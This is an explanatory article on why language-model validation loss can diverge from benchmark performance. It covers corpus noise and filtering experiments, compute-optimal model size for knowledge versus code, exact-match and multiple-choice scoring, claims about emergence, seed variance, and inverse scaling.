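The slowest hybrid had layers that could see the last 2,048 tokens. The team thinks this wide window already covers most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training does little to make the remaining full-attention layers learn to search further back. Anyone who compared these designs on a short training run would have seen equal losses and missed the difference. However, validation loss was measured on web pages and LongPPL on government reports, so averaging over tokens may not explain the whole contrast.

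### One wrong token in a long answer

In a long answer, the average loss can hide even a single token that makes the answer wrong. Suppose a correct answer has 1,000 tokens. One model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.999, but gives the remaining one, a crucial digit, a probability of only 0.01 and prefers a different digit. Its average loss on the answer is 0.0056 nats. A second model gives all 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.99, so its average loss is higher, at 0.0101 nats. If each model writes out its most probable tokens, only the second gets the answer right.

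Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that such failures are unavoidable for a wide class of transformers. Their task is copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model can copy some endlessly growing string with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. They saw the predicted trends in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B when they compared a string of zeros with the same string with a one at the end. They note that LongPPL might avoid this problem because it averages over far fewer tokens, but they argue that a model's confidence can distort perplexity even on a single token.

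### Noise in the corpus

Errors, random strings and arbitrary choices of words add to the irreducible loss of a corpus. In symbols, the split between irreducible and reducible loss is

loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where P is the distribution of text in the corpus and Q is the model's distribution. The irreducible part, H(P), is the entropy of the corpus. The reducible part, KL(P‖Q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls to zero only when the model's probabilities match the corpus exactly.

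On a single corpus, H(P) is the same for every model, so it cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's. Suppose a document consists of words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, all equally likely. Even a model that assigns each word its true probability has a loss of ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, per word. Adding such documents to a validation set raises every model's average loss. If two models predict these documents equally well, adding them also shrinks the difference between the models' average losses, but it doesn't change which model has the lower loss.

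Entropy does not cancel when losses on different corpora are compared. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.20 nats on contracts, whose entropy is 0.90, and 2.40 on fiction, whose entropy is 2.30. Its loss is lower on contracts, but it is closer to the lowest possible loss on fiction, with a gap of 0.10 nats rather than 0.30. Nobody knows the two entropies in practice, so researchers can't tell from the raw losses which kind of text the model handles better. Developers also can't choose between two training corpora by comparing each model's loss on its own corpus, because a corpus full of repeated legal notices would produce a very low loss. They need to test both models on a common validation set.

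The contents of the validation set matter because some noise is predictable. Web text contains cookie notices, navigation menus, duplicated pages and common mistakes, and a model lowers its loss by learning to predict them. A page that appears 50 times in the set counts 50 times in the average. Suppose also that one page in ten on some subject gives the wrong date. Where the date appears, a model that gives the right date a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 nats. A model that gives the right date 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has a higher loss, 0.47 nats, even though it is the more reliable source of facts.

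Quality filtering can look harmful when judged by average loss. Suppose a validation set is 90% articles and 10% boilerplate, and a model trained on filtered text has a loss 0.04 nats lower on the articles but 0.50 nats higher on the boilerplate than a model trained on unfiltered text. Its average loss is 0.014 nats higher, even though it is better on the text a user would want to read.

### Filtering experiments

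Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of conflict in *Perplexed by Perplexity*. They used a 125-million-parameter model to calculate the perplexity of every document in a training corpus, then kept half of the documents, chosen by perplexity. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, while keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma, which is mostly web pages. They then trained larger models on the full and pruned corpora, at 20 tokens per parameter, and tested them on 33 question-answering tasks. The scores below are adjusted so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100.

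| Model and corpus | Average, full corpus | Average, pruned | Symbolic problems, full corpus | Symbolic problems, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, Pile | 13.73 | 15.62 | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| 3 billion, Pile | 18.63 | 20.67 | 4.88 | 2.91 |
| 1 billion, Dolma | 13.84 | 15.35 | 3.58 | 3.44 |
| 3 billion, Dolma | 19.20 | 19.79 | 4.40 | 3.30 |

Pruning raised the average score in all four comparisons. The team found that pruning could improve task performance while significantly raising perplexity on the test portion of the original corpus. A developer who judged the filters by that perplexity could have rejected a useful one. The average score also hid a decline on symbolic problems, where scores fell in every comparison, though only slightly for the smaller models.

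Measuring loss on a clean, trusted collection instead of raw web text may not be enough to solve this problem. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied filters that score each web page by how much it resembles a high-quality collection rather than the general web. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring share of pages, varying the cut-off. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But for most of the high-quality collections, loss on the collection first fell and then rose as filtering became stricter, and with the strictest filters it was sometimes higher than with no filtering.

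To explain the conflict, the team divided one of the collections, KnowledgePile, into ten equal parts by filter score and looked at the loss on each. As filtering became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring parts were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. In effect, filtering had specialised the models in the text that mattered for the benchmark, at the expense of the rest. When the team used ARC-Easy itself as the high-quality collection, loss on it fell as accuracy rose.

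These experiments don't show that filtering is always right or that loss always undervalues it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. They trained models for many passes over each version and measured average loss on three cleaner sets: filtered web pages, educational pages and synthetic texts. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute, models of 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on it.

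Strict filters may leave too little text for a large model to learn from, so that even poor pages become worth including. Boilerplate in the validation data is unlikely to explain the result, since all three validation sets are fairly clean and showed the same trend. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the team estimates that unfiltered text might become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP, more than a million times the compute used for Chinchilla. The team chose loss as its main measure because it correlates with task performance and is smoother than scores on small benchmarks. Finding the same trend on three different validation sets supports that choice better than a low loss on any one of them would.

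### When the average works

The best argument for using aggregate loss is that larger models trained on more of the same data usually improve at many things together. If the loss falls on every source, the weighted average also falls, whatever the weights. In *Zoology*, for example, all five architectures measured at both sizes had lower loss at about 350 million parameters than at the smaller size, both on recall tokens and on other tokens. A developer who changes only the scale, keeping the architecture and pretraining mix fixed, can therefore expect the average loss to move in the same direction as the loss on most kinds of text.

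The defence is weaker for task scores. Most of the 46 tasks in the earlier count were irregular even with the data held fixed, so a lower loss on every source doesn't guarantee a higher score on every benchmark. The average is also a poor guide to how fast each skill improves, which is one reason some newer forecasting methods, such as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, use losses on individual tokens instead.

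Changing the architecture or the data filter can improve one skill while worsening another, as the recall and filtering experiments show. Changing the pretraining mix can do the same, because adding mathematics to a fixed training budget leaves less room for other data. In those cases, developers need to check the separate losses before they trust the total. Even with a fixed mix, the trade-off between parameters and training tokens can affect skills differently. Roberts and colleagues found that knowledge questions and code favour opposite sides of that trade-off.

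## Does the best model size depend on which skill the validation set measures?

Scaling studies usually choose the model size that gives the lowest validation loss for a fixed compute budget. If loss on code is lowest at one size and loss on factual questions at another, the choice depends on how much of each the validation set contains.

### Deriving the best size

Suppose the loss on one kind of text follows the usual scaling law, E + A/N^a + B/D^b. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the number of training tokens is D = C/(6N), so the loss depends only on model size:

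L(N) = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b

A larger N reduces the second term and increases the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B × (6N/C)^b

Solving for N gives the compute-optimal size:

N* = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

The irreducible loss E doesn't affect the best model size, so text doesn't call for a larger model just because it is harder to predict. For given exponents, only the ratio of A to B matters, which compares how much a small model raises the loss with how much limited training text raises it.

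If both exponents are 0.35, close to the refitted Chinchilla values, doubling A/B multiplies the best model size by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, and divides the number of training tokens by the same factor.

The table applies this to an invented example with a budget of 6×10^18 FLOP. A is 400 for code and 800 for factual questions, and B is 1,600 for both. The loss on a mixed set is a weighted average of the two losses, so its A is the same weighted average of 400 and 800.

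| Validation set | A | Best size (parameters) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code | 400 | 138 million | 7.2 billion | 52.5 |
| Half code, half facts | 600 | 246 million | 4.1 billion | 16.5 |
| 20% code, 80% facts | 720 | 320 million | 3.1 billion | 9.8 |
| All facts | 800 | 371 million | 2.7 billion | 7.2 |

If a validation set measures a mix of the two skills, the best model size is between the best sizes for each skill alone, and the weight on each skill determines where. This is true even if the two skills have different scaling exponents.

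### Testing knowledge and code

Roberts and colleagues tested whether real skills differ in this way. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP. They measured task loss on 19 datasets, nine for factual knowledge and ten for code. The knowledge datasets included TriviaQA, selected MMLU subjects, and the reading comprehension test SQuAD with its passages removed, so that models had to answer from memory.

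The team looked for patterns in nine of the datasets and checked them on the other ten. For each dataset and compute budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size, because a single formula predicting loss from parameters and tokens fitted these small datasets poorly. They compared the model size at the parabola's lowest point with the size recommended by the scaling law for Meta's Llama 3 models, which was based on ordinary validation loss.

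Every knowledge dataset had a larger optimal size than this baseline, and every code dataset had a smaller one. The pattern held in both groups of datasets. The team left the code dataset SWE-bench out of the averages because its estimated optimum at the two smallest budgets was below the range of model sizes they had trained, but its optimum was still below the baseline.

The baseline itself may be slightly off. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published Llama 3 runs. Approach 2 fits a parabola, which is symmetric around its lowest point, but the true loss curve is symmetric only if a = b. Real studies also test models spread unevenly around the optimum, and the resulting errors can grow when researchers extrapolate. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%,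 and therefore underestimated the optimal number of parameters.

A baseline that is too small would exaggerate how far the best model size for knowledge lies above it and understate how far the best size for code lies below it. The error is probably smaller at the budgets Roberts and colleagues used, where no such extrapolation was needed. It also can't explain the difference between knowledge and code, since they compared both with the same baseline.

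### Was the training mix responsible?

The standard pretraining mix was 58.4% documents rich in factual knowledge, 19.9% code and 21.7% other text. Code might therefore need more training tokens just because it made up a smaller share of the mix than knowledge-rich documents did.

If only a share p of a model's D training tokens helps with a skill, the model effectively trains on pD tokens for that skill. Replacing D with pD in the scaling law makes the best model size proportional to p^(b/(a+b)), which is the square root of p when a and b are equal. Knowledge had 2.9 times code's share of the tokens, so with equal exponents the mix alone could make the best model size for knowledge 1.7 times that for code.

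Roberts and colleagues checked this at the smallest budget by training 16 models on each of several data mixes. They varied the share of code from 11% to more than 80% and the share of knowledge from 22% to 85%. As expected from the calculation, giving a skill more relevant data raised its optimal model size, clearly for code and less regularly for knowledge. But the optimal size for knowledge rose faster as its share increased, and it was still larger than the optimal size for code at equal shares, so the mix only partly explains the difference between the two skills.

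*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) proposes two formulas for loss on a target domain. In the simpler one, the parameter and token terms are the same for every data mix, so the best model size is too. In the other, the coefficients of those terms, A and B, depend on the mix, so the best model size can change with it. The shift that Roberts and colleagues observed requires something like the second formula.

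They suggest that knowledge needs more parameters because facts are harder to compress. A model can reuse what it learns about a programming language's syntax in every program, whereas knowing one author's birthplace says little about another's. Two later papers fit this explanation:

- *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that the quality of factual recall rose roughly in line with the logarithm of parameter count across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The models came from four families, which differed in how well they recalled facts at a given size.
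- *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models trained on the same amount of data. On a four-option quiz, a tenfold increase in size went with about 19.6 percentage points more accuracy. This was much more than any one model gained from further training after its early progress. The 160-million-parameter model had seen 791 tokens per parameter and the 6-billion-parameter model only 22.

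Neither paper compares models at equal compute. For example, the largest Romanian model used nearly 40 times as much compute as the smallest. The results show that long training does not make up for a very small model, but they don't show which size is best for a fixed amount of compute.

### How much the validation set changes the answer

Meta has not released the Llama 3 validation set, so Roberts and colleagues made three, each with 20,000 samples from a different public corpus. FineWeb contains filtered web pages, FineWeb-Edu contains educational pages selected from FineWeb, and The Stack contains code.

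Each validation set measured mainly one skill. As the ratio of code to knowledge in the training mix increased, loss on The Stack fell steadily while loss on both web sets rose. A set that balanced the two skills would probably have had its lowest loss at an intermediate mix, but none of the three did.

The optimal model size was also larger when validation loss was measured on web text than on code. At the smallest compute budget, the difference was almost 50% for some training mixes and more than 30% for the standard mix. It narrowed as compute increased but was still above 10% at the three largest budgets.

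A developer could try to avoid the conflict by choosing a training mix for which the two optima coincide. At the smallest budget, this happened when the mix had about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge, compared with about a third as much in the standard mix. (The ratio estimated from the held-out datasets was 2.7.) Compared with the standard mix, this mix gave lower loss on The Stack but higher loss on the two web sets, so whether it is an improvement depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

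### What the wrong size costs

Loss changes slowly near its lowest point, so a moderate error in size costs little. When the exponents are equal, the parameter term and the data term are also equal at the optimum. A model that is m times too large reduces the first by a factor of m^a and increases the second by the same factor. This multiplies the reducible loss by

(m^a + m^−a)/2

A model that is m times too small has the same penalty. The next table shows the penalty for a = b = 0.35 and the wasted share of the training compute, which is the share that a model of the right size could do without and still reach the same loss.

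| Error in model size | Increase in reducible loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1.3 times | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 1.0% | 6% |
| 2 times | 3.0% | 15% |
| 2.7 times | 6.1% | 29% |

For a model like Chinchilla, with a reducible loss of about 0.16 nats, a 1% increase in that loss is less than 0.002 nats. The wasted compute can still be expensive in a large run. Czech and colleagues estimate that the 60% excess of tokens in their Llama 3 analysis would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. The symmetric formula gives 7% for an error of that size.

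Larger errors in model size matter more. Gopher was four times the size of Chinchilla, and its reducible loss is about 16% higher under the refitted formula. In the invented example, a developer who validated only on code would choose a model 2.7 times too small for factual questions. Roberts and colleagues found much smaller differences between validation sets. The choice of validation set therefore matters, but it would rarely ruin a training run by itself.

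The optimum is also hard to locate because the curve is flat. A model whose size is 10% away from the optimum has a reducible loss only 0.06% higher, so slight measurement noise can shift the estimated optimum by 10%. The differences of more than 10% at large budgets are therefore less certain than the 30% to 50% differences at the smallest budget.

In nats, the curves become even flatter as compute grows, because the same percentage applies to a smaller reducible loss. Roberts and colleagues note that accuracy curves might behave differently. If accuracy is an S-shaped function of loss, small models may lie on its flat lower part and larger models on the steep part. The same change in loss would then change the larger models' scores more. They did not test this, and their optimal sizes minimize the loss on correct answers rather than maximize the number of questions answered correctly.

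Their study has other limits. They changed the training mix only at the smallest compute budget, because repeating those tests at larger budgets would have required training well over 1,000 more models. They used code to represent reasoning in general, and other kinds of reasoning may have different optima. They also struggled to find large knowledge benchmarks that didn't involve reasoning.

### Evidence from other tasks

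If models train only on code, a shortage of code in the mix can't affect the result. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 such models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters. Their fitted formula was

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

Putting these constants into the expression for N* with a budget of 5.36×10^21 FLOP gives about 2.1 billion parameters. The refitted Chinchilla constants, which describe general text, give 6.6 billion for the same budget. The two studies used different tokenizers and training methods, so some of this threefold difference may have nothing to do with code. But Luo and colleagues also tested three sizes directly at that budget:

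| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The usual ratio of 20 gave a model 2.8 times as large as the best of the three, but its loss was only 1.2% higher. The increase in reducible loss depends on the estimate of irreducible loss. It is about 9% if the irreducible loss is 0.2193, as in the formula above, but 1.2% under a more flexible formula that had no irreducible loss and predicted all three results better.

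The best model size may also depend on the programming language. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted a separate law to each of seven languages, using 60 runs per language. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varied considerably, and was higher for Python than for Rust. Roberts and colleagues had also found smaller optimal sizes on Python-only benchmarks than on benchmarks covering many languages, and suspected that their mix contained too little of the rarer languages. Yang and colleagues gave every language the same token budgets, so scarcity can't fully explain the differences they found.

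The results for reasoning are less uniform. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, analysed public leaderboard scores for hundreds of models. Skill at MATH, a set of competition problems, depended more on training tokens (coefficient 0.774) than on parameters (0.432). HellaSwag depended more on parameters (0.840) than on tokens (0.384). But BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, also seemed to depend more on parameters, although with considerable uncertainty. This result doesn't fit a simple division in which knowledge needs parameters and reasoning needs data.

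The optimal sizes in that analysis are much less credible than the direction of the differences between tasks. The fitted relation is nearly a straight line in the logarithms of parameters and tokens, so the predicted optimum is usually at one end of the allowed range. With 4×10^21 FLOP, the predicted optimum is 70 million parameters and 9.5 trillion tokens for MATH, but 4.45 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens for HellaSwag. The MATH optimum would require about 136,000 tokens per parameter.

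In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura and colleagues found a similar contrast by training their own models, each on 125 billion tokens. These models contain many separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so adding experts increases the total parameter count with little change in compute. As the team added experts, pretraining loss kept falling and results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept improving, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter and then declined. A developer who chose the number of experts by loss would have used too many for mathematics. The team expects that a larger training corpus could increase the best number of experts for mathematics.

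With the number of tokens fixed, the usual scaling law predicts that extra parameters always help, so it can't produce such a decline. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) describes another exception, in models trained on networks of linked facts. Even with very long training, their test loss on reasoning fell and then rose as model size increased. The best model size grew in proportion to a measure of the fact network's complexity.

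In a narrow domain, ordinary validation loss can be a good guide to the best model size. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on the moves of human games. At each of 11 compute budgets, the size with the lowest loss on held-out games was close to the size that solved the most chess puzzles, whether models had one attempt at each puzzle or 16. Games and puzzles require much the same skill, so the validation loss did not average in unrelated skills.

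The best size also depends on how developers will use the model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) considered models that sample several answers to each question. Halving the model's size allows twice as many samples for the same compute. The team fitted scaling laws to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and averaged the results over eight tasks. For a fixed amount of compute for answering questions, the best models were much smaller than those chosen by validation loss alone and trained on far more tokens per parameter. When the team trained such models, they outperformed models sized by the usual rule.

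### Comparing training corpora

The choice of validation set can also change which training corpus appears better. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed this by comparing Gadre's models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama. They plotted task performance against loss on two validation sets, C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The tasks were HellaSwag and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage).

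| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on 100 programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two corpora look equal | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns use the same models and task scores, and differ only in the loss used to match the models. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 scored higher than models trained on RedPajama, even when the C4 models had worse loss on code.

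The likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, while C4's filters removed most of it. A model trained on C4 therefore has to be larger, or train for longer, to reach the same loss on code as a RedPajama model. Matching models by code loss pairs a C4 model with a weaker RedPajama model, so the C4 model does better on tasks that have little to do with code. Matching by loss on C4 favours RedPajama in the same way, because the C4 models were trained on that kind of text.

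Noisy tasks are unlikely to explain the reversal, since Lourie, Hu and Cho chose tasks with especially clean trends for this comparison. Their plots show which corpus gives the better score at a given loss, but a developer usually wants to know which gives the better score for a given amount of compute. The developer can find out by comparing the task scores of models trained with equal compute, which doesn't depend on any validation set.

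## Why can loss fall while a benchmark score stalls, jumps or drops?

Choosing a better validation set removes only part of the mismatch. Even task loss, measured on a benchmark's own correct answers, can fall steadily while the score stays flat, jumps or drops. The scoring rule often causes this by turning smoothly changing probabilities into right-or-wrong marks. But some jumps and drops remain when researchers use smoother measures.

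### Answers that must match exactly

Suppose the correct answer to a problem has 20 tokens, and the benchmark counts an answer as correct only if all 20 match. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, a sampled answer is correct with probability p^20. The table also gives the probability for shorter answers, and the expected number of wrong tokens if mistakes are independent.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss (nats per token) | 5-token answer correct | 20-token answer correct | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
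|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

As the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the success rate on 20-token answers rises from 12% to 82%, while the loss falls by less than 0.1 nats per token.

A model with an average loss of ℓ per token on an answer of n tokens samples exactly that answer with probability exp(−nℓ). Suppose each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss on 20-token answers, starting from 0.4. The success rates at five successive sizes are then 0.03%, 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The loss falls by the same proportion at every step, but the two smallest models appear unable to do the task.

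A given percentage fall in loss raises the score most when ℓ = 1/n, where the success rate is 1/e, or 37%. This happens at a loss of 0.2 for 5-token answers, 0.05 for 20-token answers and 0.01 for 100-token answers. Scores on tasks with longer answers therefore start to rise sharply later, even if the model is improving equally fast at all the tasks.

Real benchmarks depart from this calculation in several ways. Their questions differ in difficulty, which spreads the rise over a wider range of model sizes. Benchmarks that check only the final answer accept many different wordings, so a model's chance of success is higher than you would predict from its loss on one reference solution. A model that always writes its most probable token needs each correct token only to rank first. If it gave every correct token a probability of 0.6, it would get the answer right every time, despite a loss of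 0.51. Its score on that question changes all at once, when the only correct token not yet ranked first becomes the most probable.

### Multiple choice depends on the wrong options

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of long answers, but their scores depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the effect through each step of the calculation, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The evaluator starts with the log probability of the correct answer and takes its exponential to get a probability. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share:

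share = P(correct option) / sum of P(option) over all listed options

The model gets the mark if the correct option has the largest share.

For each question, the team measured the rank correlation between training compute and the result of each step across a family of models. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation for the log probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Taking the exponential didn't change the correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. After the team divided by the options' total probability, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and converting the resulting shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

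The division weakens the correlation because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale. For example, a larger model may learn that a question calls for the name of a metal, which makes every metal among the options more probable. In the team's data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rose together, but for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

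Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.10 to 0.15, while one wrong option rises from 0.08 to 0.20 and the others stay negligible. The loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.90, but the model now picks the wrong option. The correct option's share of the total probability across the options falls from 56% to 43%, so a continuous score based on that share would also get worse. Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric therefore doesn't guarantee a predictable curve if the metric still compares the correct option with particular wrong ones.

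Like an average over tasks, a benchmark's total score can be more regular than the scores on individual questions. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the average probability of wrong options isn't enough to forecast accuracy, because the score on each question depends on that question's own options. They suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option, but did not test whether these trends extrapolate to larger models.

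### Does the metric create emergence?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that researchers can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, a developer could see loss fall smoothly and still be unable to predict which new abilities the next model would have.

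Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric. They relied on the exact-match calculation above. If loss follows a power law in model size, the score on long answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply, although nothing abrupt has happened inside the models. A small test set makes the jump look more sudden, because a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on it.

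They checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy appeared to jump. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. Under this metric, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

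The team also examined published claims about BIG-bench. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy. That count would mean little if these were the metrics that researchers used most. But the team also took tasks where the multiple-choice accuracy of Google's LaMDA models had jumped, and the jumps disappeared when it rescored the models with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the probabilities. The team also produced artificial jumps in image models, for instance by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a chosen threshold.

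These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, and the comparisons on fixed outputs are especially convincing because only the scoring changed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not claim that every jump has this cause, and they state that language models may still have emergent abilities. A jump that comes from the metric can also matter in practice, because someone who needs a correct sum gains little from an answer with one wrong digit. A developer can use edit distance to see that small models are improving, but still has to work out when the sums will become reliable.

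Researchers still disagree about how much the choice of metric explains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises the 2023 paper as showing that apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, accepts this explanation for some cases but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations, and its evidence includes the loss thresholds reported by Du and colleagues. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary.

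Part of this evidence comes from following a single model through training. Sudden changes during one run make it less plausible that all abrupt learning is an artifact of scoring, but they don't settle whether performance also changes suddenly between model sizes.

### The same recipe can succeed or fail

A different explanation is that results can vary with the random seed, and most scaling studies train only one model at each size. The seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data, so two runs with the same data and settings can still differ. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to see how much the seed matters.

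In the main experiment, models learned addition on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The team trained models from 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, runs that mostly failed and runs that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy generally rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

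Suppose a successful training run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs would rise steadily from 9% to 81%. A study with only one run at each size would have a 57% chance of showing a single clean jump, at a size that depends on luck, and a 41% chance of showing at least one drop as the models grow. The same steady rise in the chance of success can therefore look like a breakthrough in one study and a nonmonotonic trend in another.

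Exact match did not create the two clusters. Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in each correct answer and averaged it over the test problems. This measure changes continuously, yet the runs still formed two groups. (The team used the worst token because errors were rare, and averaging over all tokens would have hidden them.)

The results also partly support the idea of a threshold. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and no smaller model learned to add longer numbers. But most runs still failed until the models were larger, so a study with one run per size could greatly overestimate how large a model has to be to learn the task.

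Training a large model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for MMLU the team started from the openly released 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained 80 such versions on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they did not produce a valid option. At 10%, the versions split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better at only 10%.

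In the 10% mixture, the loss on MMLU also split into separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The pretraining loss of the same kind of runs formed one smooth, nearly symmetric cluster, so a developer couldn't have told from it that only some versions could answer multiple-choice questions. However, the versions differed mostly in whether they had learned the answer format, rather than in the knowledge that MMLU tests. The 80 versions also shared most of their pretrained parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how often complete pretraining runs would diverge.

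A test of English grammar suggests how such a split can arise without much effect on average loss. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler, incorrect rule moves the first one. Both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the incorrect rule moves "doesn't". A model can score about 100% with either rule on questions like those in the training data. Most of the six-layer models also scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored 0%.

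### When larger models do worse

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023, *Inverse Scaling*) ran a public contest for examples of inverse scaling and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. People who reviewed a sample of each winning task agreed with at least 98% of the answers they checked, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the results.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested Google's PaLM models on the winning tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives percentage accuracy on two of the tasks.

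| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |

Accuracy on the Redefine task falls as models get larger, a pattern called inverse scaling. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, which is now 4. A model that has learned more from its training text assigns a higher probability to 3, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on such knowledge and less on the prompt. The same learning helps a model predict ordinary text, where π nearly always has its usual meaning, so loss can improve while accuracy on Redefine gets worse.

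Hindsight Neglect shows U-shaped scaling, in which scores fall and then recover as models get larger. The prompt gives ten solved examples about whether someone was right to take a bet. In all of them, good bets win money and bad bets lose it. The final question breaks this pattern because the player wins a bad bet, with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5. The expected result was a loss of $46.70, so taking the bet was a mistake.

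Wei, Kim and colleagues propose that the smallest models answer at random, medium-sized models learn to judge a bet by its outcome, and the largest judge whether it was worth taking. On this account, the medium-sized models have become better at an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. The researchers call this explanation speculative because they did not test it directly.

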